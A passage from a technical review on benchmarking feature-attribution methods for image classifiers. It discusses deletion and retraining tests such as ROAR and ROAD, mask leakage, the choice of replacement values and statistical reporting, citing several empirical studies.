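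These values are much higher than those for deletion, but one of the highest is misleading. The "sensitivity" score is the positive attribution on target photographs divided by all attribution there, positive and negative, so a method that rarely gives negative scores automatically gets close to 1. B-cos, which modifies the network so that it produces its own maps, is one such method. On mosaics of two very similar dog breeds, which the networks can barely tell apart, alpha with the ResNet-50 was 0.98 for sensitivity but 0.24 for precision, the share of positive attribution that falls on the target class. The near-perfect agreement on sensitivity probably reflects how often each method gives negative scores, not whether it finds the right dog.

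In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) tried to raise alpha by changing how the network is trained. They added partly blacked-out and blurred images to the training data so that the tests' altered images would be less unfamiliar. They also replaced the usual training objective with focal loss, which discourages overconfidence. They trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets, including birds, cars and human embryos, and compared 12 attribution methods with eight tests.

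Together, the two changes raised alpha by 0.07 on average, but the effect varied widely. On the car photographs, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a test that hides the highest-scored regions and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that hides the lowest-scored regions. On the bird photographs, RISE ranked first among four perturbation-based methods in a deletion test for about 60% of images before the changes and over 80% after.

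The significance tests in this study are weaker than they look. Gomez and Mouchère used the bootstrap, resampling their images with replacement 5,000 times and recalculating alpha each time. They then compared the 5,000 values from one network with the 5,000 from another as if each value were a separate observation. With this method, an experimenter can make almost any difference significant by drawing enough resamples. A confidence interval for the change in alpha would have been more informative.

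They also estimated what share of their 100 to 200 images a comparison needs to keep the same winner with 95% probability. The winner is the method that ranks first on the most images. With ordinary training, comparisons needed an average of 26% of the images for four gradient-based methods and 70% for four perturbation-based methods. For the perturbation-based methods, the changes in training raised alpha by 0.11 but also raised the share of images needed from 70% to 76%. A higher alpha therefore doesn't guarantee that fewer images are enough to keep the same winner, perhaps because alpha also reflects agreement about the lower ranks.

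*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rankings hold across datasets and networks instead of across images. It ranked 13 attribution methods on models that read scanned documents, using eight datasets and four models. For each of 17 tests, a Friedman test first checked whether the methods differed at all, and the methods were then compared in pairs. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about four would appear significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. A Holm correction guards against this by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

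Many differences in rank were not significant, even between some methods that were far apart. One test could hardly separate the methods because it scores each explanation 0 or 1, and most scores were 0. Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation (which replaces one group of features at a time) and integrated gradients had the best average ranks for faithfulness.

However, significance testing did not remove the influence of the replacement value. Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values in the attribution methods as in the tests, which in a linear model guarantees that occlusion gets the best deletion score. They chose the values that lowered the models' performance least when substituted for random features, and did not rerun the ranking with other values. A significant lead for occlusion could therefore be repeatable across all eight datasets and still depend on the choice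 of replacement values.

### Whether images differ in which method suits them

Alpha can be low even when the test is good, because different attribution methods may be more faithful on different images. A perfect test would then rank the methods differently from image to image. For example, integrated gradients with a black reference input ignores black pixels, so a good test should rank it lower for a killer whale than for a bright yellow bird.

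Some evidence supports this explanation. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines the maps of several methods, with weights chosen to optimise a quality measure, and reports that no single method seems able to explain every prediction faithfully. Fresz and colleagues found that most correlations between methods were close to zero on mosaics of cats and sports cars, with a maximum of 0.54, and concluded that different methods struggle with different images. Noisy scores would also produce low correlations, but on these mosaics alpha for precision was 0.88 for eight methods with the ResNet-50, so the noise was too small to scramble the ranking.

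The test itself causes some of the disagreement. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, switching the replacement from the mean to random colours lowered alpha under MoRF from 0.37 to 0.13 with the same network, images and maps. Differences in how well the maps suit each image can't explain this drop on their own, so the replacement must have added noise or changed what the test measures.

Gevaert and colleagues measured noise directly for a related test, Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the resulting drops in output with the sums of the removed pixels' attribution scores. They ran it 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variation between runs on the same image with the total variation. On large photographs, the test's results were much noisier when it removed single pixels than when it removed segments of the image. The segment version also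 had a higher alpha. Measurement error therefore probably explains part of the low alpha for single pixels, although removing segments also measures a somewhat different property of the map.

The same design could show whether disagreement between images in deletion tests with random colours is noise, by running the test several times on each image with new colours each time. If the ranking of methods stays the same across runs on each image but differs between images, the disagreement is a stable property of the images. If the ranking changes from run to run, the disagreement is noise. Even a stable ranking would not prove that the test measures faithfulness, because a grey patch can also affect the model's output for an image in a consistent but misleading way.

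The objection therefore supports the test but not the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average score. If the best method really does change from image to image, the overall winner is the wrong choice for many images. The average can still be useful to someone who must choose one method for a whole system and cares about its total score, but it gives a doctor little assurance that the map for one particular scan is right.

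### What a comparison should report

A comparison of two methods should report the difference between their scores on each image, averaged over all images, with a confidence interval. Pairing the scores removes much of the variation that comes from some images being easier than others. If the two methods' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, which is within the range Tomsett and colleagues found for MoRF, a paired comparison needs only 40% as many images as an unpaired one for the same precision. Separate confidence intervals for each method don't reflect this gain, and they can overlap even when one method reliably scores better.

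Recent papers use several versions of this approach. *CASE* (2025) replaces the top 5% of each map and applies a paired t-test to the drops in confidence. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports 95% bootstrap intervals for a test set of 565 images and marks the methods that do not differ significantly from the best one.

The win rate should be reported with the average difference because the two can favor different methods. If method A leads method B by 0.02 on 60 images and trails by 0.10 on the other 40, A wins on most images but B has the better average, by 0.028. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it is based on, which requires less computation. The two methods' scores were very similar overall, but DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images in most tests, while DeepLIFT won on the majority of MNIST images in almost all tests. Results can also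 differ by class. Tomsett and colleagues found that maps of frogs generally scored better than those of other classes under MoRF and worse under LeRF.

None of these figures covers variation in anything that the experiment held fixed. Ten thousand images classified by one network are still a sample of one network, so a claim about an architecture needs several training runs with different random seeds, and a broader claim needs several architectures. Methods such as RISE and SmoothGrad, which use random masks or noise, need repeated runs too. The comparison also needs at least two removal baselines, with a separate result for each. An invented example with five trained networks shows why:

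| Replacement | Average lead of A over B | 95% interval | Images on which A wins | Networks on which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0.030 | 0.026 to 0.034 | 62% | 5 of 5 |
| Random colours | −0.012 | −0.016 to −0.008 | 46% | 0 of 5 |

Both intervals exclude zero, and the ranking is the same for all five networks within each row. Pooling the rows would give A an average lead of 0.009 and hide the reversal.

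## Retraining experiments: the shape of the mask reveals the class

A deletion test can rank methods the same way on every image and every trained network and still give the wrong attribution maps high scores. Retraining tests such as ROAR are open to this error because retraining not only gets the network used to grey patches but also lets it learn where the patches tend to lie for each class.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is in the left or the right half of an image. A good attribution map ranks the object's pixels highest, so the test removes the object and leaves a grey hole. A network retrained on these images never sees an object, but it can learn that a hole on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays at 100%, which is the worst possible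 score under MoRF, although the map found the right pixels. A useless map that ranks empty background highest also leaves the accuracy at 100%, so both maps get the same score.

The mask is the binary map that marks which pixels were removed, so it includes the position of the hole. Mask leakage occurs when the network gets class information from the shape of the mask instead of from the remaining pixel values.

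### The leak in bits

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an image $x$ and its class $C$ it is

$$I(x;C) = H(C) - H(C\mid x),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the image and $H(C\mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Two equally common classes have an uncertainty of 1 bit. An image that settles the question carries 1 bit about the class, and an image that gives no clue carries 0.

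Rong and colleagues use mutual information, $I$, as a stand-in for the accuracy of a retrained network, but the link is only approximate. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy lies between $(I+1)/2$ and an upper limit that also rises with $I$. This range is 75% to 89% if the altered images carry 0.5 bits of information about the class, and 70% to 85% if they carry 0.4 bits. Because the ranges overlap, a map that leaves slightly less information can still allow a higher accuracy.

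Let $x'$ be the altered image and $M$ the mask. The information that determines the test result then splits into three terms:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

Feature information is what the altered image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what can be learned about the class from the mask alone. The mitigator is what the mask would still add about the class for someone who has seen the altered image. When the mask is hard to infer from the altered image, the mitigator is large and cancels the mask information.

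In the left-or-right example, the good map gives these values:

| Hole | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit | 100% |
| Impossible to detect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits | 50% |

The object is removed in both rows, so the remaining pixels don't show which side it was on, but the mask always does. If the hole is visible, the network can read the mask from the image, and providing the mask separately adds nothing. If perfect retouching hides the hole, the image looks like plain background and the network has to guess. Only the lower row scores the good map correctly.

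Rong and colleagues think the test should measure feature information. That is debatable, because the formula counts everything that both the mask and the pixels reveal about the class as mask information. Suppose the object casts a shadow on its own side of the image, and the map removes the object but not the shadow. The remaining pixels then reveal the class on their own. Feature information is still 0, because someone who knows the mask learns nothing more about the class from the shadow. High mask information therefore shows that the mask could reveal the class, but the remaining pixels may reveal it too.

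### Why a constant fill gives the mask away

The mitigator is zero when an observer can reconstruct the mask exactly from the altered image. Rong and colleagues call a replacement that allows this an invertible imputation ("imputation" is statisticians' term for filling in missing values). Filling the removed pixels with a colour that no real pixel has would be invertible, because every pixel of that colour must be a removed one.

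The dataset mean comes close to this. Digital images usually store each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the mean of a dataset is almost always a fraction such as 125.3. Unless the experimenter rounds the mean, no original pixel can have this value. Even a rounded mean forms flat specks or patches that rarely occur in a photograph.

Changing the replacement colour at random would probably not hide the mask either. In CIFAR-10, the values of adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so a pixel unrelated to its neighbours stands out. Black partly hides the mask in images of handwritten digits on a black background, because removed background pixels look the same as before.

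Rong and colleagues tested how visible the mask is by training a small network with three convolutional layers to label each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image as original or replaced. When the replacement value was the mean, the network made almost no errors. A classifier such as ResNet-18, which has many more layers, should easily learn the same distinction.

### A classifier that sees only masks

A visible mask is harmless if the class cannot be predicted from it. Rong and colleagues measured how well masks predict the class on CIFAR-10, using eight attribution methods. These were integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its basic form and in SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. The researchers computed maps for a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of the test images correctly, and turned each map into black-and-white masks at several removal levels.

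They then trained new ResNet-18 networks to predict the class from the masks alone. Accuracy reached almost 80% on masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 10% for guessing. The masks thus contained nearly as much usable information about the class as the photographs.

A map can reveal the class through its shape and still be faithful. People can recognise a horse from its silhouette, and if a network also recognises horses by their shape, a faithful map would mark something like that silhouette. A test that lowers a map's score for revealing the class may therefore give a faithful map a lower score.

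The mask-only result also doesn't prove that a retrained network uses the mask. When Rong and colleagues replaced the pixels that the same method ranked highest with the mean and retrained, accuracy peaked at 75.6%, below that of the mask-only network. An ideal classifier could have ignored the remaining pixels and done at least as well as the mask-only network, so the retrained networks must not have used all the information in the masks.

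### Which class the maps explain

Most attribution methods explain the score of one chosen class, and the choice of class affects what the mask can reveal. If the experimenter explains the predicted class, the mask depends only on the image and the network, but if they explain the true class, it also depends on the correct label.

If every photograph in a dataset shows a cat and a dog, and its label names one of the two at random, no classifier can get more than 50% of the labels right. A map for the true label highlights the labelled animal, so deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a hole over that animal. A retrained network can then predict the label from the position of the hole and reach 100%. A map for the predicted class highlights the animal that the original network guessed, so a network that relies on the hole is still right only half the time.

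*Don't be fooled* (2023) shows the same effect in general terms. If a method explains the true label, a fixed fraction of the features can predict the class better than all the features. It concludes that attribution methods should not have access to true labels, and suggests using the model's predicted label instead.

Rong and colleagues write of explanations "for the prediction" but do not specify whether they explained the predicted or the true class. Their mask-only accuracy of almost 80% is consistent with either. A mask that perfectly encoded the predicted class would allow 84.5%, the original network's accuracy, and one that perfectly encoded the true class could allow 100%. If they explained the true class, explaining the predicted class instead would reduce the leakage.

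*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a more explicit, step-by-step description of ROAR, in which the explained class is taken from the model's output. This keeps the label from entering the mask directly, but the mask can still leak the class. In the left-or-right example, the network's prediction is always correct, so the hole reveals the class as well as it would if the label were used.

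### The effect on the ranking

Leakage raises accuracy after retraining, which counts against a method under MoRF and in its favour under LeRF. Rong and colleagues describe an extreme case for LeRF, in which a map removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network could identify the class from the location of the removed pixels, so the map could get a perfect score without showing anything about what the classifier uses.

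Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad shows this pattern on CIFAR-10. With the mean as the replacement value, it came last of the four versions of integrated gradients under MoRF and first under LeRF. Rong and colleagues then repeated the test with an interpolated fill, which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise to make the mask harder to detect. Under MoRF with retraining, the order changed as follows:

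| Rank | Dataset mean | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | **With SmoothGrad** |
| 2 | With VarGrad | Integrated gradients |
| 3 | With SmoothGrad-Squared | With SmoothGrad-Squared |
| 4 | **With SmoothGrad** | With VarGrad |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. Across all eight methods, the rankings change less, with a correlation of 0.68. On Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of dishes, the correlation is 0.48.

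A second reversal appears in the accuracies for the SmoothGrad versions of integrated gradients (IG) and guided backpropagation (GB). Lower accuracy after retraining is better here:

| Pixels removed | IG, mean | GB, mean | IG, interpolated | GB, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **74.9** | 76.3 | **69.7** | 72.8 |
| 30% | 75.6 | **74.9** | **67.3** | 71.6 |
| 50% | 75.0 | **73.4** | **67.5** | 70.5 |
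| 70% | 73.7 | **72.2** | **66.5** | 67.8 |
| 90% | **65.2** | 68.0 | 60.4 | **59.4** |

When the test removes between 30% and 70% of the pixels, guided backpropagation scores better than integrated gradients with the mean as the replacement, but worse with the interpolated fill. Each score is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of less than one point. At 90%, the order reverses under both replacements, so the ranking also depends on the share of pixels removed.

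Anyone who can identify the mean-filled pixels could compute the interpolated image from the mean-filled one, so the interpolated image cannot contain more information about the class. It does hide which pixels are original. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy is 5 to 8 points lower with the interpolated fill than with the mean fill. This gap is a rough estimate of how much the visible mask helped. It probably includes some help other than leakage, since a network that knows which pixels are fake can also make better use of the real ones.

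The gap is large enough to reorder methods that score within a few points of each other, but it explains only a small part of the remaining accuracy. When half of the pixels are replaced with interpolated values, the retrained network still classifies 67.5% of the images correctly. The interpolated values may still reveal part of the mask, and the unreplaced pixels can also contain a lot of information.

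### Information in the pixels that survive

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute high accuracy after retraining to surviving pixels rather than to the mask. They removed the top-ranked 90% of pixels, retrained, and repeated each run five times. Lower accuracy is better, yet every method did worse than a random order on average:

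| Dataset | Random order | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **78.6** | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | **63.3** | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| STL-10 | **60.2** | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |

STL-10 contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10, also in ten classes. On MNIST, the original network had an accuracy of 99.0%, and removing 90% of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

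They attribute this to MoRF removing pixels with high positive scores and leaving the negative ones in place. A negative pixel counts as evidence for another class, but it can become evidence for the correct class after the removal. Suppose 100 images share a certain feature, 60 of them from class B and 40 from class A. The feature counts in favour of B and against A, so the test deletes it from the images of B and leaves it in those of A. Every image that still has the feature then belongs to A. A retrained network can learn to treat the feature, previously weak evidence for B, as certain evidence for A.

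Handwritten digits show the effect. In one example, the pixels that remain from a 7 form a 1, and in another, those that remain from a 9 form a 4.

An accurate map can have negative scores on the object itself. A classifier usually converts its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature can raise the right class's raw score and still lower that class's probability. Suppose two classes have equal raw scores, and a feature adds 0.5 to the right class and 2 to the other. The probability of the right class falls from 50% to 18%, so a correct explanation of that probability gives the feature a negative score.

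Mask leakage could produce the same table, and Cai and colleagues did not train a classifier on masks alone. But they did remove pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores, which removes the negative pixels too. In the case they illustrate, which uses integrated gradients, accuracy after retraining fell to 6% below that of random removal. The outline of the deleted region still depended on the image, so the outline alone was not enough to keep accuracy high in this case. This supports their account, though it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from leakage.

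The signs of the scores cannot explain the whole ranking found by Rong and colleagues either. Integrated gradients and its SmoothGrad version can both give negative scores, but one ranked first and the other last when the replacement value was the mean.

The spread of the removed pixels also affects accuracy after retraining, even when the mask is random and so contains no class information. Song and colleagues compared deleting scattered single pixels with deleting one rectangle of the same total area on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. At the smallest share removed, accuracy was 76% with scattered pixels and 66% with the rectangle. At the largest share, it was 62% and 5%. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

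This gives compact maps an advantage in retraining tests. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods before deleting pixels. Blurring uses no information about the network and can only discard detail, but it generally improved the ROAR scores, most clearly on the bird photographs. They found the same tendency with the interpolated fill, so hiding the mask does not remove this bias.

### Explainers that learn a code

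Leakage can be much worse when the method that selects the features is itself trained. Some methods train two networks together, a selector that picks the features to keep and a predictor that classifies the image from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that such a pair can encode the prediction in the selection. For example, the selector could first classify the image, then keep one pixel in the top left corner for every cat and one in the bottom right for every dog. The predictor would need only the pixel's position. The pair would classify very well from a single pixel, but its explanation would be an arbitrary code for the class.

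A predictor that was not trained jointly with the selector has not learned the code. Jethani and colleagues use this in EVAL-X, a check based on an independent predictor that estimates the class probabilities from any subset of the input. If the predictor trained with the selector predicts the class well from the selected features but the independent one predicts it poorly, the selector and its predictor have probably learned a code.

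The usual training objective replaces unselected features with a fixed value and feeds the result to the predictor. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of cases, the selector and predictor that would be best if the mask carried no information do not minimise this objective. Selector-predictor pairs that pass information through the mask achieve a lower loss, so better optimisation would make the leak more likely.

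ROAR resembles this arrangement, with the attribution method as the selector and the retrained network as the predictor, but the attribution method doesn't adapt to the retrained network. Any code arises by accident, because maps for different classes have different shapes. In Ra-NEM, the attribution method that Møller and colleagues trained on the deletion test, the selector learns while the classifier stays fixed. The two can't develop a code together, but the selector could still learn to produce shapes that the classifier happens to associate with a class.

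### Networks that are not retrained

Most deletion tests don't retrain the network. The network therefore hasn't learned to associate patterns of replaced pixels with classes, and it can use the outline of the replaced region only if it already responds to similar shapes.

The fixed network seems to make little use of the mask when the replaced pixels are scattered. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rong and colleagues, the test replaced half of the pixels with the mean, using MoRF and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. The fixed network then classified 14.7% of the images correctly, which is little better than guessing, while the retrained network reached 75.0% on the same kind of images. The masks did contain information about the class, since a network trained to classify the masks from this method reached almost 80% accuracy.

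*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) nevertheless treats leakage as a concern for standard insertion and deletion tests, so it adds a test with a less visible fill. The concern is better supported for compact masks. Petsiuk and colleagues had already worried that a classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on a fixed ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. They covered the object with a black or grey mask of the same shape, so a pair of sunglasses became a sunglasses-shaped patch. For comparison, they cut each mask into four squares and moved each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour, but its shape should give no useful hint about the class.

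The broken mask also leaves parts of the object visible, so accuracy should be higher with it whether or not the network uses the shape. To allow for this, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared black and grey with a third way of hiding the same pixels, layer masking, which carries the mask through the layers of the network and extends neighbouring values across the edge of the hole, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image. If the gap in accuracy between the object-shaped mask and the broken mask is smaller for black or grey than for layer masking, the network is probably using the outline.

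This was the case on average, and the difference was especially large for objects with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks. For T-shirts, accuracy could be higher when a T-shirt-shaped hole covered the whole garment than when the broken mask left part of it in view. A deletion test that removes such an object would underestimate how much the network relied on it, and would give too low a score to an attribution map that found the object.

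Colour adds to this effect because sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey, so a hole in the same colour looks like the object. The replacement can also push the prediction towards the wrong class. With black masks, the network often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and it misclassified a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a kite or a vulture. In these cases, accuracy falls too far and a map that selects the bird gets too much credit, so the replacement value affects the direction of the error as well as its size.

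Training on images with grey patches reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A ResNet-50 trained this way still seemed to rely on the mask's outline for sunglasses and megaliths. The outline mattered little for pizzas and crates because they filled most of the image.

The pattern of removed patches can also mislead a fixed network without revealing the class. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed square patches of 16×16 pixels, either at random or in order of importance according to saliency maps from a separate dataset. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole removal, from the intact image to the empty one. Lower values are better under MoRF:

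| Network and removal | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, black | **0.181** | 0.340 |
| Standard ResNet-50, grey | **0.240** | 0.374 |
| Standard ResNet-50, layer masking | 0.577 | **0.484** |
| ResNet-50 trained with grey patches, grey | 0.723 | **0.624** |

With black or grey patches, a random order beats the saliency maps on the standard network. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword puzzle, which are both ImageNet classes, while the most important patches tend to form one connected region. The saliency maps beat the random order with layer masking, or when the network is trained with grey patches. They also won with black and grey when Balasubramanian and Feizi removed irregular segments that followed the contours of the image instead of squares.

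## Tests of more realistic replacement values

If rankings change because grey squares and coloured static distort the network's output, more realistic replacements should make the rankings more stable. Researchers have tried three kinds: pixels interpolated from their neighbours, patches generated by a model, and an image computed for each network.

### Filling a pixel from its neighbours

Rong and colleagues designed their interpolated fill to stop the outline of the removed region from revealing the class. They call it noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

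$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The weights add up to 1. Direct neighbours count twice as much because a diagonal neighbour is two steps away on the pixel grid.

Suppose one pixel is missing, its direct neighbours have the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and its diagonal neighbours have the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal neighbour has a weight of 1/12. Both groups sum to 2.4, so the filled value is 2.4/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.6, whatever the original value was. The method then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, a network could learn to detect filled pixels because they exactly equal the weighted mean of their neighbours.

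When two adjacent pixels are missing, the value of each depends on the other. If the known neighbours contribute 0.55 to the first pixel $p$ and 0.20 to the second pixel $q$, the equations are $p = 0.55 + q/6$ and $q = 0.20 + p/6$, which give $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$. A larger hole gives one equation per missing pixel. Each equation involves at most eight other pixels, so the system is sparse and a computer can solve it quickly. Before noise is added, every filled value lies between the darkest and brightest surviving pixels around the hole, so a large hole becomes a smooth blend without texture.

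Rong and colleagues' deletion test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses this fill and does not retrain the model. Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR, which retrains the model and fills removed pixels with the mean colour.

### Agreement between removal orders

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods at each removal level and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings from different tests. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101, the collection of larger photographs of dishes:

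| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, interpolated | Food-101, mean | Food-101, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | **0.61** | −0.26 | **0.26** |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | **0.58** | **0.32** | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | **0.84** | 0.12 | **0.81** |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | **0.94** | 0.02 | **0.81** |

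The last two rows are the best evidence for ROAD. With the interpolated fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking on either dataset, so an experimenter who only needs the ranking can skip retraining and save computing time.

On CIFAR-10, the interpolated fill also makes the two removal orders, MoRF and LeRF, agree much better. The four versions of integrated gradients rank the same under both, which they did not with the mean fill. Rong and colleagues suggest that mask leakage may have caused much of the disagreement.

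On Food-101, agreement between the removal orders improved with retraining but fell without it, from 0.32 to −0.03, which means no agreement. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but the result without retraining is the one that applies to ROAD, which skips retraining. They explain that the methods' curves on Food-101 are often so close together that small differences change the ranking. The drop is too large to be random variation between runs, since the standard deviation of both correlations over five runs is at most 0.01. However, those runs used the same network and photographs, so they don't show whether such small differences would persist on new photographs.

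### A fill that is harder to detect

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to fill gaps by competing with a second network that tries to tell filled pixels from original ones. It produced the most natural-looking images. It also hid the mask best, judging by the errors of a separate network trained to find the filled pixels. If visible masks were the main reason why MoRF and LeRF disagree, the GAN should have given the best agreement, but it did so in only one of four cases:

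| MoRF–LeRF correlation | Mean | Interpolated | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with retraining | −0.01 | **0.61** | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, without retraining | 0.01 | **0.58** | −0.07 |
| Food-101, with retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 | **0.32** |
| Food-101, without retraining | **0.32** | −0.03 | −0.44 |

Hiding the mask is therefore not enough to make the two orders agree. The GAN probably puts back some of what the test removed. When the test replaced the half of the pixels that integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked highest, the original CIFAR-10 network still classified 66.6% of the images correctly with the GAN fill, compared with 45.6% with interpolation and 14.7% with the mean. The GAN can also invent content, such as the new patterns it gave a dog's body in one example. It produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Rong and colleagues recommend the interpolated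 fill because it avoids these problems and needs no training or tuning.

The two realistic fills do agree fairly well with each other. These are the correlations between rankings under different fills, without retraining:

| Fills compared | CIFAR-10, MoRF | CIFAR-10, LeRF | Food-101, MoRF | Food-101, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and interpolated | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Mean and GAN | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.35 | −0.41 |
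| Interpolated and GAN | **0.78** | **0.79** | **0.86** | **0.70** |

The rankings of the eight methods under the two realistic fills have a correlation of 0.78, which suggests that the choice among realistic fills matters less than the choice between a realistic fill and a flat colour. At that correlation, a method still typically moves by one or two places, which can change which method ranks first. Both fills also take their content from the surrounding pixels, so the rankings may agree partly because the fills fail in the same way.

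### ROAD on ImageNet

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* is a recent paper that uses ROAD. It introduces a version of integrated gradients whose path from the reference input to the real image adds coarse structure before fine detail. It compares this method with nine others on ImageNet, using three networks.

The rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.31 for ResNet-18, 0.45 for VGG16 and 0.54 for InceptionV3. These correlations are higher than on Food-101, but some methods still rank very differently under the two removal orders. SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels, ranks fourth under MoRF on ResNet-18 and last under LeRF.

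The top of the ranking changes less. The new method comes first under LeRF on all three networks. Under MoRF, it comes first on one and second on the other two, where its gap to the leader is below 0.003 and could be due to chance.

According to the paper, the test used ROAD "with a fixed imputer". This could mean a constant colour, which ROAD was designed to replace, or the same fill for every method. The second reading fits better with the paper's mention of random noise in the fill. The difference matters because the mean and interpolated fills gave nearly unrelated LeRF rankings in experiments by Rong and colleagues, so a reader can't tell from the name ROAD alone what the test did.

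### Scoring a replacement before ranking methods

Blücher and colleagues propose a way to judge a replacement without using any attribution method. Their reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score is the mean probability of the original class as the test removes patches in random order, which equals the average height of the random curve. The reference is the untouched image, and an image is out of the model's scope if the network's output on it is unreliable. Despite the name, a high score is good because it means the network still recognises the original class.

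The reference is needed because the replacement can itself make the network confident in a different class. If the test pastes in part of a photograph of a bus, the network may predict "bus" with high probability. A reliability score based on the highest probability of any class would then be high, whereas R-OMS falls because the original class has lost probability. Flat patches can have the same effect by making the network predict "checkerboard".

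Blücher and colleagues sorted their 40 test setups by R-OMS. The consistent MoRF rankings were at the high end, while the LeRF rankings agreed best at medium scores. The following figures are correlations with how closely each setup's ranking matched the most common one:

| Setups sorted by | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| R-OMS | **0.79** | 0.45 |
| Highest probability of any class | 0.59 | 0.11 |
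| Number of patches | 0.57 | **0.53** |

R-OMS therefore predicts well which MoRF tests will agree, but for LeRF it is a slightly worse predictor than the patch count. The most common ranking may not be correct, and a different mix of setups could have made another ranking the most common.

A diffusion model gave the highest R-OMS scores on both versions of ResNet-50. The newer version also scored high with flat patches, which it had learned to ignore, so a high score doesn't always require a realistic fill. Flat colours and patches from other photographs worked better with a few large patches, while inpainting worked better with many small ones, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly. An experimenter therefore has to measure R-OMS for the particular combination of fill, patch size and network.

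A high R-OMS score can also hide two problems. First, the fill may restore what the test removed. A fill that restored every patch perfectly would get the highest possible score, but the deletion test would then measure nothing. Second, the shape of the mask may reveal the removed object (mask leakage). When Blücher and colleagues cut the patches along object outlines, R-OMS rose for the simple fills, which they relate to the leakage found by Rong and colleagues. A network that recognises a dog from the shape of the hole stays confident, but this doesn't make the test more reliable.

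### Removing information or staying realistic

Picard and colleagues measure realism and the removal of information separately. They measure removal by replacing more and more of the image and recording how far the network's raw class scores fall. They measure realism by the distance to the nearest training image, as in their analysis of insertion.

They found that the existing replacements which lowered the class scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data, and none did well on both measures. Samek and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they compared blur with random colours.

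A better fill might reduce this trade-off but probably can't remove it. Almost all the training photographs show an object from one of the classes, so an image without evidence for any class is unusual.

The accuracies from the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rong and colleagues fit this pattern. Accuracy is highest with the GAN, lower with interpolation and lowest with the mean, and the images look less natural in the same order. The accuracies alone can't show how much of the difference comes from better-preserved surroundings and how much from restored content.

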